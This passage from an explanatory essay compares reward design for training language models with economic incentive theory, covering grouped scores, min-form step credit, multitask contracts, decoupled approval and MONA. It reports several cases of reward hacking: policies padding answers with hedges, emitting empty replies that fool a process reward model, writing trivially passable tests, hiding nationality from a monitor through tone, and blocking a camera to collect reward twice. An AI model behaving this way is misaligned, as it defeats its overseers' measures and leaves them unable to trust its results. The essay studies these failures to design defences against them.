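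P = Φ( (Δ − m) / v ) − Φ( (−Δ − m) / v )

Here m is the difference between the two scores, v = √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It then groups the responses so that this probability exceeds a threshold p* for every pair in a group. It ranks the groups by average score and gives each response its group's rank as its reward.

For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ at 10 and p* at 0.8. If every score in the Wimbledon example has a standard deviation of 2, the scores for Djokovic (−1.3) and one of the women's doubles champions (−8.2) have a probability of about 0.86 of being within 10 points of each other, so the two answers can share a level. For Djokovic and the men's doubles champion Juan Sebastián Cabal (−15.4), the probability is about 0.07. The algorithm puts these two answers on different levels even though both are correct, because it can remove small errors but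 not large ones.

The number of levels varies from prompt to prompt, so the result is less drastic than pass/fail. Grouping lengthened training by a modest 15% or so on average. A more serious weakness is that dropout estimates a reward model's uncertainty, which may differ from its error. The estimated uncertainty can be low for a bias that appeared throughout the training data.

Designers can also build the levels into the reward model from the start. According to *Discretizing Reward Models*, Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) train ordinal reward models, which sort responses into ordered grades. The models learn these grades from labels that record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Such labels contain human judgements about which differences are large, but using them requires new data and a new reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues aimed to improve overall accuracy and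 did not measure oversensitivity separately.

### Experiments with grouped scores

The researchers first tested reward clustering on the Ties prompts with four reward models. They treated all correct responses to a prompt as equally good and all incorrect ones as equally bad. Each cell in the table gives discriminative ability, then specificity, both in per cent. The tolerance is 10% of the normalised spread of scores for a prompt.

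| Reward model | Raw scores | Grouped scores | Cutoff at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

Grouping raised the average of the two numbers for every reward model. GRM gained the most, rising from 69.2 to 80.6, but it also lost the most discriminative ability. Averaging the four dropout runs without grouping them did not help, so the benefit came from the grouping.

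Setting the cutoff at the median reduced Skywork V1's discriminative ability from 99.2% to 67.6%, and the other models had similar results. A median puts half the responses on each side whatever their quality, so if six of eight responses are good, two of the good ones are grouped with the bad ones. This is the misplaced cutoff described in the theory, and it shows that using few levels doesn't help unless they roughly match real differences in quality.

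Two other results weaken the case for grouping. RewardBench 2's own, stricter accuracy measure counts a prompt as a success only if every correct response outscores every incorrect one. Grouping reduced this accuracy from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM, because one group that mixes correct and incorrect responses is enough to fail a prompt. In a separate test of the number of dropout runs, the researchers reported a specificity of only 43.6% for Skywork V1 with four runs, barely above the raw score's 42.4%, so the size of the gain for that model is uncertain.

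The second experiment tested directly whether a coarse reward stops a policy from learning a bias. The researchers built preference data with a primary goal, following precise instructions, and a spurious one, using hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In one dataset, 90% of the comparisons concerned the instructions and 10% the hedging; in the other, the split was 80–20. They trained a reward model on each dataset, then trained policies against it.

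On the 80–20 mixture, the policy trained on raw scores improved at first, then hedged more and more and became worse at the task. Early in training, it said the answer to a riddle was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it wrote "You could be a Casino possibly" and added "possibly" to its reasons too. The policy trained on grouped scores gave a plain answer by step 64. It still learned to hedge a little, but maintained its performance on the task. On the 90–10 mixture, training on raw scores also reduced performance, but less.

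This experiment also tested clipping, which limits the influence of a flawed score by capping extreme values, in this case the most extreme 20%. Clipping did well on the 90–10 mixture but failed badly on the 80–20 one. The researchers suggest that when the spurious preference has more weight, clipping may sacrifice the primary goal instead of containing the exploit. This seems plausible because clipping removes differences at the extremes, where a large gap may well reflect success at the task, and leaves small differences in the middle untouched. A coarse reward tends to keep the large differences and remove the small ones.

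The third experiment is closest to ordinary practice. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on about 60,000 prompts without a verifier, using either raw or grouped scores from the same four reward models. They used two strengths of KL penalty, ran each setting three times, and tested the trained models on two mathematics benchmarks and one for following instructions. Grouping did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons. The researchers count the other 14 as unchanged and report no significant losses.

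However, some of the results counted as "unchanged" were bad. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average score on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4. One of the three runs answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, which made the standard deviation 28.3, so the difference was not significant. Policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so grouping may not have caused the failure, but three runs are too few to tell.

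On MATH, grouping helped most where training on raw scores made the model worse. The model scored 47.2 before training. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, its score fell to 20.8 after training on raw scores, but only to 45.1 with grouping. With GRM and the weaker penalty, it fell to 39.5 on raw scores and 45.9 with grouping. Training on Skywork V1's raw scores improved the model, and grouping added about a point more. This fits the theory, which predicts the greatest benefit when the errors in the score are large.

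The experiments make a good case that grouping can protect a policy from a biased reward model. However, they all use the same base model and training algorithm, and the theory assumes that errors are equally large in every class. The researchers also warn that coarse rewards may slow learning and so lower the best performance a policy reaches.

### Coarseness in time

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task is also coarse, and it leaves the policy fewer signals to exploit than step-by-step rewards do. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded an agent for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and did not finish the race. A reward for winning alone would have given it no reason to circle. But the survey notes that a model rewarded only for its final answer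 can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

For language models, intermediate rewards often come from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that policies exploit these models because reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. This sum depends on the number of steps as well as their quality, so a policy can raise it by producing more of the kind of step that scores well.

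One example from training is a wrong, nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps described an approach, and the other six made mistakes in carrying it out. The early steps scored well, so summing the scores gave them credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every later step got a negative credit. Training on such credits teaches the policy to describe approaches and avoid attempting solutions.

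Cheng and colleagues keep the step rewards but replace the sum with a minimum. In this min-form credit assignment, a solution is worth as much as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's reward as its credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice they multiply each step's reward by a weight:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then sum as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest reward (they set T at 0.1). In the example, all nine steps then get a negative credit, and the most negative goes to the first mistake. Extra good steps no longer add anything, because they cannot raise the minimum. This reply to the critics of step rewards concedes part of their case, since it also makes the reward coarser. Two solutions with the same worst step have the same value, whatever else they contain.

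With summed rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score over five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the min form, training was stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. With a reward only for correct final answers, the average reached 48.3, but training took about three times as many steps as with the min form to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

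The minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it. At about step 270, the step rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these empty openings high scores. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on step rewards alone. In another variant, which compared each response with the average step reward of the others, the policy put its whole answer into a single step.

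The best remedy they found was to add a final reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems, about 800 of them. With the min form, this prevented the late hacking and raised the average to 53.3. The summed version still collapsed at step 25. Training with the min form also collapsed, at step 365, when they doubled the weight of the step rewards on a related model. The policy had begun to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted.

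These benchmark results probably overstate the benefit of step rewards. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which leaves out a later collapse. Nearly all of the improvement from 48.3 to 53.3 came from one benchmark, AMC23. On the other four, the combination averaged about 46.0 and final-answer rewards alone about 45.3. On two other base models, the combination gained 3.8 and 2.7 points, spread more evenly across the benchmarks. Step rewards seem to speed up learning, but in these experiments they were safe only when combined with a coarse final reward.

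### Why employers pay in steps

Many employers use only a few pay levels, even though much of contract theory favours finer distinctions in pay. Economists have several explanations, but most have little to do with manipulation.

One reason to use coarse rewards is that detailed ratings are expensive. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) models a worker who chooses high or low effort and an employer who sorts the resulting data into ratings, with a wage for each. The motivating example is a call centre that uses speech-analysis software to rate conversations as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. More informative ratings cost more to produce, and the employer minimises the total of wages and monitoring costs. The employer does best when each rating covers a range of a single quantity, the strength of the evidence for high effort, which is the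 term in square brackets in Holmström's formula.

The benefit of extra ratings can shrink quickly. Li and Yang solve an example in which the evidence is uniformly distributed between −1/2 and 1/2 and the worker's utility is the square root of the wage. If effort lowers the worker's utility by c, their formulas give an average wage of 27c² with two ratings, 25c² with three and 24c² with infinitely many. An employer would therefore want a third rating only if it cost less than 2c². As data processing becomes cheaper, the best number of ratings rises or stays the same.

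The worker in this model chooses only effort and cannot tamper with the data, so the model does not cover manipulation. The argument is also weak for reward models, which produce a continuous score as easily as a coarse one. It is stronger where people grade the responses, because each extra distinction takes them time.

In *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance* (Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones, 2023), the worker is the one who wants a coarse measure. Athletes and executives often help to choose the measures that determine their pay. In the model, the worker first chooses a signal of output, the employer then offers pay based on that signal, and the worker decides how hard to work. The worker can always get the best deal available with a signal that has only two values.

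Suppose hard work costs the worker 0.1 and always produces output worth 1, while slacking costs nothing and produces it half the time. If the employer sees output directly, a wage of 0.2 for success induces hard work. The worker gains 0.1 after the cost of effort and the employer keeps 0.8. Now suppose the worker chooses a signal that is "high" after every success but also after 60% of failures. Slacking is now less likely to cost the worker the wage, so the employer has to pay 0.5 to induce hard work. The worker gains 0.4, and the employer keeps 0.5, the same as if the worker had slacked for no pay.

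The worker makes the measure less precise but does not falsify it, since the employer knows exactly how the signal works before offering a contract. Mahzoon and colleagues therefore attribute coarse pay to the worker's bargaining power. Their result gives a designer no reason to choose a coarse reward, and an ordinary policy, unlike the worker, does not choose its own measure before training.

The third explanation does involve manipulation, but as a cost of coarse pay. In *Recognition Rules and Accounting-Based Compensation*, Bonham (2019) argues that executive bonuses often have a floor, a cap and a jump at a target because accounts record gains and losses imperfectly. He cites a survey in which 70% of bonus plans had these features. A company that has made a valuable product may not record the gain until it sells the product. If a gain might go unrecorded, the owner has to pay more when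 one is recorded, or the manager will have too little reason to produce it.

A flat bonus can work like a graded one if larger gains are more likely to be recorded in the accounts. Suppose a manager receives 100 for any recorded gain, and the accounts record a gain of 50 half the time and a gain of 100 every time. The pay has only two levels, but the manager can expect an average of 50 for the smaller gain and 100 for the larger, and so has an incentive to pursue the larger one.

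Accounts can also contain large gains and losses that are not real, for instance when the market price of a bond moves but the company will hold the bond until it matures. An owner may then cap pay to spare the manager this risk, though this weakens incentives at the extremes. A jump in pay at zero can arise when the accounts record losses more readily than gains. In Bonham's model, which does not include false reporting, the manager can change the company's real operations to reach such a target, even if this lowers expected earnings. When the jump arises because gains go unrecorded, the owner accepts some of this behaviour in return for exposing the manager to less risk.

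The flat bonus example also applies to training. Suppose a checker runs one test, chosen at random from a hundred, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The reward has only two levels, but a response that would pass 60 of the tests earns 0.6 on average, and inflating that number by five adds 0.05, as it would under a linear rule. A two-level reward therefore removes the gain from small inflations only if the checker treats responses of similar quality alike.

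## The case for weak or noncontingent rewards

Weak and noncontingent rewards limit how much someone can gain from a false pass, which coarse rewards cannot do. But the main economic argument for weak and noncontingent rewards applies even when nobody cheats. Most jobs include some work that the employer can measure and some that she can't, and a strong reward for the measured work draws effort away from the rest.

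### Two tasks and one measure

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrate the problem with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics said that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills covered by standardised tests, and that a fixed wage would be better.

In the model, a teacher chooses t₁, her effort on basic skills, and t₂, her effort on higher-order thinking. Test scores equal t₁ plus random error, and nothing measures t₂. She earns a salary plus α for each point of the score. Effort has a private cost C(t₁, t₂), and its results are worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school. The best slope is

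α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task's marginal cost rises as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ is how much a unit of effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for her time and negative when doing one makes the other easier. As before, r is her risk aversion, and s² is the variance of the measurement error in the scores.

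The numerator is the school's net gain from an extra unit of t₁, once the teacher has adjusted t₂. She earns nothing for t₂, so she does it only until its marginal cost reaches zero. Each extra unit of t₁ raises that marginal cost by C₁₂, and she brings it back to zero by cutting t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂. The school therefore gains B₁ and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. The denominator adjusts for risk as in Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model of the salesperson.

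Suppose C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5, r·s² = 1 and B₁ = 1. If higher-order thinking is worth nothing to the school (B₂ = 0), the best slope is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. It falls to 0.29 if B₂ = 1 and to 0 if B₂ = 2. For larger B₂ the formula gives a negative slope, which would reward teachers for low scores. Since a teacher can usually lower scores without effort, the school would do better to set the slope at zero.

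A bonus can have a large effect on the teacher's effort. Suppose she would put 0.67 units into each task without one. With the same costs, a bonus with a slope of 0.57 raises her effort on the first task, t₁, to 1.43 and cuts her effort on the second, t₂, to 0.29.

The case for a weak reward depends on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete. If they help each other, the value of the unmeasured work is a reason to make the reward stronger. With C₁₂ = −0.5 and B₂ = 1, the best slope is 0.86, which is higher than it would be if higher-order thinking had no value.

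Unlike the 1987 argument for a slope below 1, the case for weak rewards does not depend on risk. Setting r to zero in the multitask formula gives slopes of 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three cases above, so it can be best to attach no reward even to a perfectly accurate measure.

The case for a small bonus depends on the teacher doing some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it. Holmström and Milgrom point out that most earlier models assumed an agent who does nothing without incentive pay. If the teacher would put no effort into the unmeasured work anyway (t₂ = 0), keeping the bonus small doesn't protect any of that work.

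### When the best bonus is zero

Their separate fixed-wage result uses an example from home building. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The burden of the work on the contractor depends only on his total hours, however he divides them. He is content to work some number of hours, say eight a day, without a bonus. If he ignores the unmeasured side of the job, the job is worthless to the homeowner.

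Under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on quality, so he spends all his hours on speed and the job becomes worthless. If speed is penalised, he spends no time on it. Under a fixed wage, he doesn't mind how he divides his eight hours, and he follows the homeowner's wishes.

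A one-cent bonus does as much damage as a large one because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes for the contractor. When the tasks compete less closely, the multitask formula gives a gradual reduction in the slope. Other models yield a flat contract from a different premise, that the agent loses little by telling small lies. The example depends on the eight unpaid hours, since a contractor who did nothing without a bonus would also do nothing for a fixed wage.

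Employment practice broadly fits the theory. Holmström and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, where firms tended to use their own salespeople instead of independent agents when they found individual sales hard to measure. In fast food, franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. The evidence is indirect, though. Home-building contracts rarely reward punctuality, but Holmström and Milgrom plausibly suggest that this may also be because customers often change the design, which would cancel the clause.

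In his Nobel lecture, Holmström concludes from 25 years of work on incentives that firms should usually avoid strong financial incentives, and should sometimes not pay for performance at all. One of his examples is the bank Wells Fargo, which pushed its branch managers to sell more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The false accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools faced pressure over test results, an investigation found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools it examined.

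This advice is for organisations that have other ways to direct people. Holmström notes that firms can restrict what employees do, choose which tasks to combine in a job, and promote people who make a good impression. Career incentives can be strong enough to make bonuses unnecessary, or so strong that employees waste time pleasing their superiors. An employee on a fixed salary may therefore still have much to gain from good work, but a policy with a constant reward has no career incentives.

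Some of the other tools carry over to model training. In Holmström and Milgrom's analysis, restrictions can replace incentives and matter more when performance is hard to measure. The designer of the Countdown-Code environment could make test.py read-only, which would remove one way to get a false pass without changing the reward. Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks to another with weak incentives. A designer could similarly train one model on tasks with reliable tests and another on tasks without them, although each model would miss what it could have learned from the other's tasks.

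### A distorted measure

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that weak incentives can be best even when the agent is risk-neutral and the measure contains no noise. In his model, the agent knows more than the principal about the circumstances in which he acts, so the principal sees the measure but cannot tell whether raising it was useful. She also cannot base pay on true value, which rules out the usual solution of selling the whole outcome to the agent.

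Suppose a garage pays a mechanic a share b of the repairs he bills. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the bill on any car, but adds 1 to true value only on the half that need work. Effort e costs him e²/2 per car, so he sets e = b on every car. Average true value is then b/2 and his average cost is b²/2. Value minus cost is largest at b = 1/2 and falls to zero at b = 1, where the cost of the pointless repairs cancels the net gain from the useful ones.

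With costs of this form, the best slope is

b* = average of (v × m) ÷ average of m²

where m and v are the effects of one unit of effort on the measure and on true value. If unnecessary repairs are easier to bill, so that each unit adds 2, the best share falls to 0.2. If they add 1 to the bill but cost the garage 1 in lost goodwill, it falls to zero.

The formula depends on how effort changes the measure and true value, so a high overall correlation between the two is not enough to justify a strong reward. By the same reasoning, a reward model's accuracy on existing data does not show what training against it will do.

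The mechanic wastes effort on unnecessary repairs, so a strong incentive does harm even when the repairs themselves hurt nobody. A policy that pads its answers wastes some computing time, but the greater loss is usually the honest work that the padding displaces. Baker's formula gives the right direction for a learned policy, but the slope would depend on how training trades honest work against padding.

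### Data that lose their value when they matter

A school or a garage wants to motivate someone, but a bank that uses a credit score or a university that uses an exam mostly wants information. Strong incentives can make that information less reliable too. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2022) study a decision-maker whose data become less informative the more her decisions depend on them. They find that she should commit to giving the data less weight than their informativeness seems to justify.

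A simple version shows why. Each applicant has a true quality q and a talent for gaming g, both unknown, independent and with mean 0 and variance 1. The decision-maker gives each applicant a grade of w times the measure. Gaming pays in proportion to w, so the measure is q + w·g. She wants the grade to be close to q, and her average squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to quality, and the second comes from differences in gaming. The total error is smallest at w = 0.59. If she analysed the data from this rule, she would find that 0.74 times the measure best predicted quality. Raising the weight to 0.74 would help only until applicants responded. If she kept re-estimating the weight, she would settle at 0.68, with an average error of 0.32 instead of 0.29.

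The damage comes from differences in the talent for gaming. If everyone inflated the measure by the same amount, she could subtract it.

In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball extends the idea to a score that combines several features, each of which the person being scored can distort by spending effort or money. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than their predictive value warrants, to discourage distortion. It gives others more weight so that the score remains correct on average.

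A developer who regularly retrains a reward model faces a similar temptation. If the current policy has not yet learned to exploit a feature, the latest data will make the feature look reliable, and retraining will give it more weight. The models by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball suggest limiting that weight in advance, although neither covers a policy that keeps getting better at gaming the reward during training.

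Sometimes it is best to give an informative signal no weight in the reward. For example, OpenAI hides a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) from graders so that the reasoning stays informative.

### From employees to policies

A pretrained language model can answer questions, follow instructions and write code without any reward from the current reinforcement learning run. These existing abilities are a policy's closest equivalent to unpaid work, and they make the fixed-wage result more relevant to language models than to policies that start from random behaviour. The experiments on grouped scores give this some support, since training on one reward model's raw scores left the policy much worse at mathematics than it had been before.

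A salary is enough to get eight hours from a contractor who already wants to work them, but developers usually train a policy to do something it can't yet do reliably. A constant reward at best preserves the skill a policy already has. Experiments are needed to show how a policy actually behaves under constant or random rewards.

A weak reward is a possible compromise, provided that training does not divide rewards by their standard deviation and so undo the change. Its effect depends on what opposes the reward. If training maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

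(reference probability) × e^(reward/β)

With β at 0.04, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Cutting the slope to a fifth reduces the multiplier to e⁵, or about 148.

Suppose that on a very hard prompt the reference model never succeeds honestly and produces a false pass once in a million attempts. With the full reward, the best policy produces the false pass almost every time. With a reward a fifth as strong, it does so about once in 6,700 attempts. But on an easier prompt, which the reference model solves honestly 1% of the time, the weaker reward raises honest success to only about 60%, while the full reward raises it to almost 100%. The false pass stays rare on the easier prompt under either reward, because an honest solution receives the same reward and is far more common to begin with. Weakening the reward therefore protects most on prompts that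 the policy cannot solve, and its main drawback is lower honest success on prompts that the policy could learn to solve.

### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI training. They describe the quality of an output by N dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, of which the evaluation covers only K. The AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. If dimension i has true importance wᵢ and earns a reward rᵢ, the agent acts as if its weight were

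λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers

(1 − λ)·wᵢ for one that it does not

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The rest of its behaviour comes from values it has internalised, which correspond to the teacher's unpaid work. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that evaluation doesn't cover, and conclude that any optimised agent will hack its reward.

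Suppose two dimensions are equally important, with w₁ = w₂ = 1, and quality in each equals the square root of effort. The evaluation covers only the first, with r₁ = 1, and λ is 0.5. The agent then gives the dimensions weights of 1 and 0.5 and spends 80% of its effort on the first. Total quality is about 5% below the maximum, which an even split would achieve.

Wang and Huang present the result as following from axioms that no alignment researcher should deny, but the proof also needs the formula for the weights, which they call a behavioural regularity assumption. The result depends mostly on this assumption, because once the uncovered dimensions have the lowest weights relative to their importance, it follows almost immediately that they are neglected.

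The axiom about evaluation is also broader than the proof. The axiom is that an evaluation compresses N dimensions into fewer, by any method, but the proof covers only evaluations that leave out whole dimensions. Many evaluations do leave some out, but a single overall score need not. In the example above, a reward equal to q₁ + q₂ compresses two dimensions into one, yet it would lead the agent to divide its effort perfectly because true value is the same sum.

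λ is hard to estimate for a trained policy. Wang and Huang propose comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a policy that has learned to skip difficult tests everywhere would behave the same in both conditions. Its estimated λ would be zero, indicating no distortion, even though the reward produced the habit. The method would detect a policy that reasons about graders, but it could miss one that acts from habit.

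The assumption of a fixed budget is also weak, because training can improve several skills at once. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a covered dimension may help an uncovered one. Their theorem also compares the agent with an ideal division of effort, not with the same policy before training, so a policy could improve on every dimension and still count as distorted.

In Wang and Huang's model, a noncontingent reward would lead the agent to divide its effort ideally. If every rᵢ were zero, each weight would be (1 − λ)·wᵢ, exactly proportional to true importance. Wang and Huang exclude this case by assuming positive rewards on covered dimensions. The result arises because their agent always spends its whole budget and never needs a reward to become more capable, so the model includes the harm of a strong reward but not the benefit.

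They also propose a distortion index for each dimension, the agent's weight divided by the true weight, which a developer could estimate before deployment. Ranking dimensions by this index is useful, but their claim that a covered dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort is wrong. For example, if three equally important dimensions have indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5, under the same square-root rule the second gets only 12% of the effort instead of a third, because so much goes to the first.

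A second theorem concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a tenth of all pairs interact, 10 tools give 14.5 dimensions on average and 100 tools give 595. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool would therefore cover 69% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 17% with 100. The arithmetic is sound, but it counts every dimension equally, and many interactions may matter little. Wang and Huang also conjecture that an agent above some level of capability would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They say they have not proved this.

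### Cutting one link

A constant reward cannot be hacked, but it also discards everything a policy could learn from the measure. Researchers in reinforcement learning have looked for narrower changes. They identify one route a policy could use to gain from manipulation, make the reward independent of that route, and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

An agent can also manipulate its reward by influencing how that reward is learned. This is possible in some systems because they act on what they have learned so far while still learning what people want. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to value. Being a banker would bring the child a reward of 10, and being a doctor a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its own values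 by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother. It would do so even with a penalty of 2 for reaching her, although the penalty lowers its reward whichever career is right.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them only reveals what they think. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that no action changes the average of the reward functions the agent expects to learn.

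Unriggability, the weaker property, leaves room for manipulation. In another example, a coin toss determines whether a chess-playing agent takes white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the reward, so that it gains when its side loses. The chance of getting a reward for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

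Language-model developers often get part of this protection by training a reward model first and freezing it while the policy learns. The policy regains some influence if people later label its outputs and the developer updates the reward model. Freezing also leaves the reward model's existing errors in place. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an uninfluenceable process requires the designer to settle a great deal in advance. Even "asking a parent" needs a definition of asking and of a parent. An agent that cannot influence its reward function may still be able to manipulate a measure the function depends on.

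*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of agents tampering with their feedback. Normally an agent receives feedback on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback can earn itself a high score. With decoupled approval, the agent samples a second action from its policy and asks for feedback on that one instead. Training then adjusts the probability of the second action.

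Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 0.6, or tamper, which deserves 0 but makes any feedback read 1. With ordinary feedback on the action the agent takes, tampering earns 1 and working earns 0.6, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the agent tampers half the time and asks for feedback on a separately sampled action instead. Working then gets an average score of 0.8 (1 when the agent has tampered and 0.6 when it hasn't), and tampering gets 0.5 (1 when the agent has tampered and 0 when it hasn't). Tampering now raises the scores of both actions rather than only its own, so training favours working.

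The protection depends on the kind of corruption. If tampering changed the feedback to 1 for tampering and 0 for working, training would favour tampering whenever the agent already tampered more than 37.5% of the time. The approach also needs an evaluator who can judge an action the agent has not taken, so a designer could not simply run the tests and report the result. Uesato and colleagues compared their agents with otherwise equivalent ones that requested feedback on the action they were taking, which separates the effect of decoupling from that of rewarding only immediate approval.

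### Approval without outcomes

The third proposal deals with manipulation that takes several steps. Because ordinary reinforcement learning credits early actions with later rewards, a policy can learn to prepare a manipulation in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove that credit. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each action a in situation s only on

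r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge without seeing the outcome. Plans can still extend far into the future, but training reinforces a step only if it looks sensible to the overseer in advance. In the terms of this debate, the reward for each step is noncontingent on what happens afterwards.

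Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments built to make multi-step manipulation easy to study. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for valid and correct tests, and another for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for the later result. The measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from withholding that credit.

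In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and casting doubt on the same figures when the applicant was English. It triggered almost no penalties, but changing the nationality on an application still changed its decisions. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

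The remaining environment was a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural-network version, taken from the original project's released data. After ordinary training, the agent cheated by blocking the camera in 91.5% of runs and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of runs.

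These are strong results, but the approval in the grid came from a value function for the behaviour the researchers wanted. Adding noise to the approval made the fully short-sighted agent less reliable. Allowing training to look several steps ahead restored performance, but the cheating returned when it looked too many steps ahead. Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon that gave good performance without cheating, though a designer who cannot recognise the cheating would not know when to stop extending the horizon.

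The separation from outcomes also has to be complete. In another loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application. The model being trained no longer got credit for its own later choices, but it learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Farquhar and colleagues describe ways to construct approval that range from using an overseer's own prediction to using the full observed result. When approval uses the full observed result, MONA is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

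MONA does not prevent manipulation within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. An agent could also mislead the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which becomes harder as systems become more capable.

MONA can also prevent a policy from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which experts first took for a mistake when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested trying better monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary when overseers can no longer detect important kinds of manipulation.

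A practical system would need to learn its approval signal, since nobody can supply a correct value function for most tasks. Heath tried this in the camera environment by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, then using the difference between them as approval. In his best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, which he attributes to too little training. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it doesn't show whether a policy that learned to exploit the classifiers would start blocking the camera again.

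## Whether cutoffs reduce manipulation or concentrate it

Jensen blames cutoffs for much of the gaming in company pay, but the experiments with grouped scores suggest that coarse rewards can protect a policy from small errors in a measure. These claims can both be true, because the effect of a cutoff depends on how many scores lie just below it and on how much harder it is to manipulate a score by a larger amount. We can vary these two factors separately in a small model.

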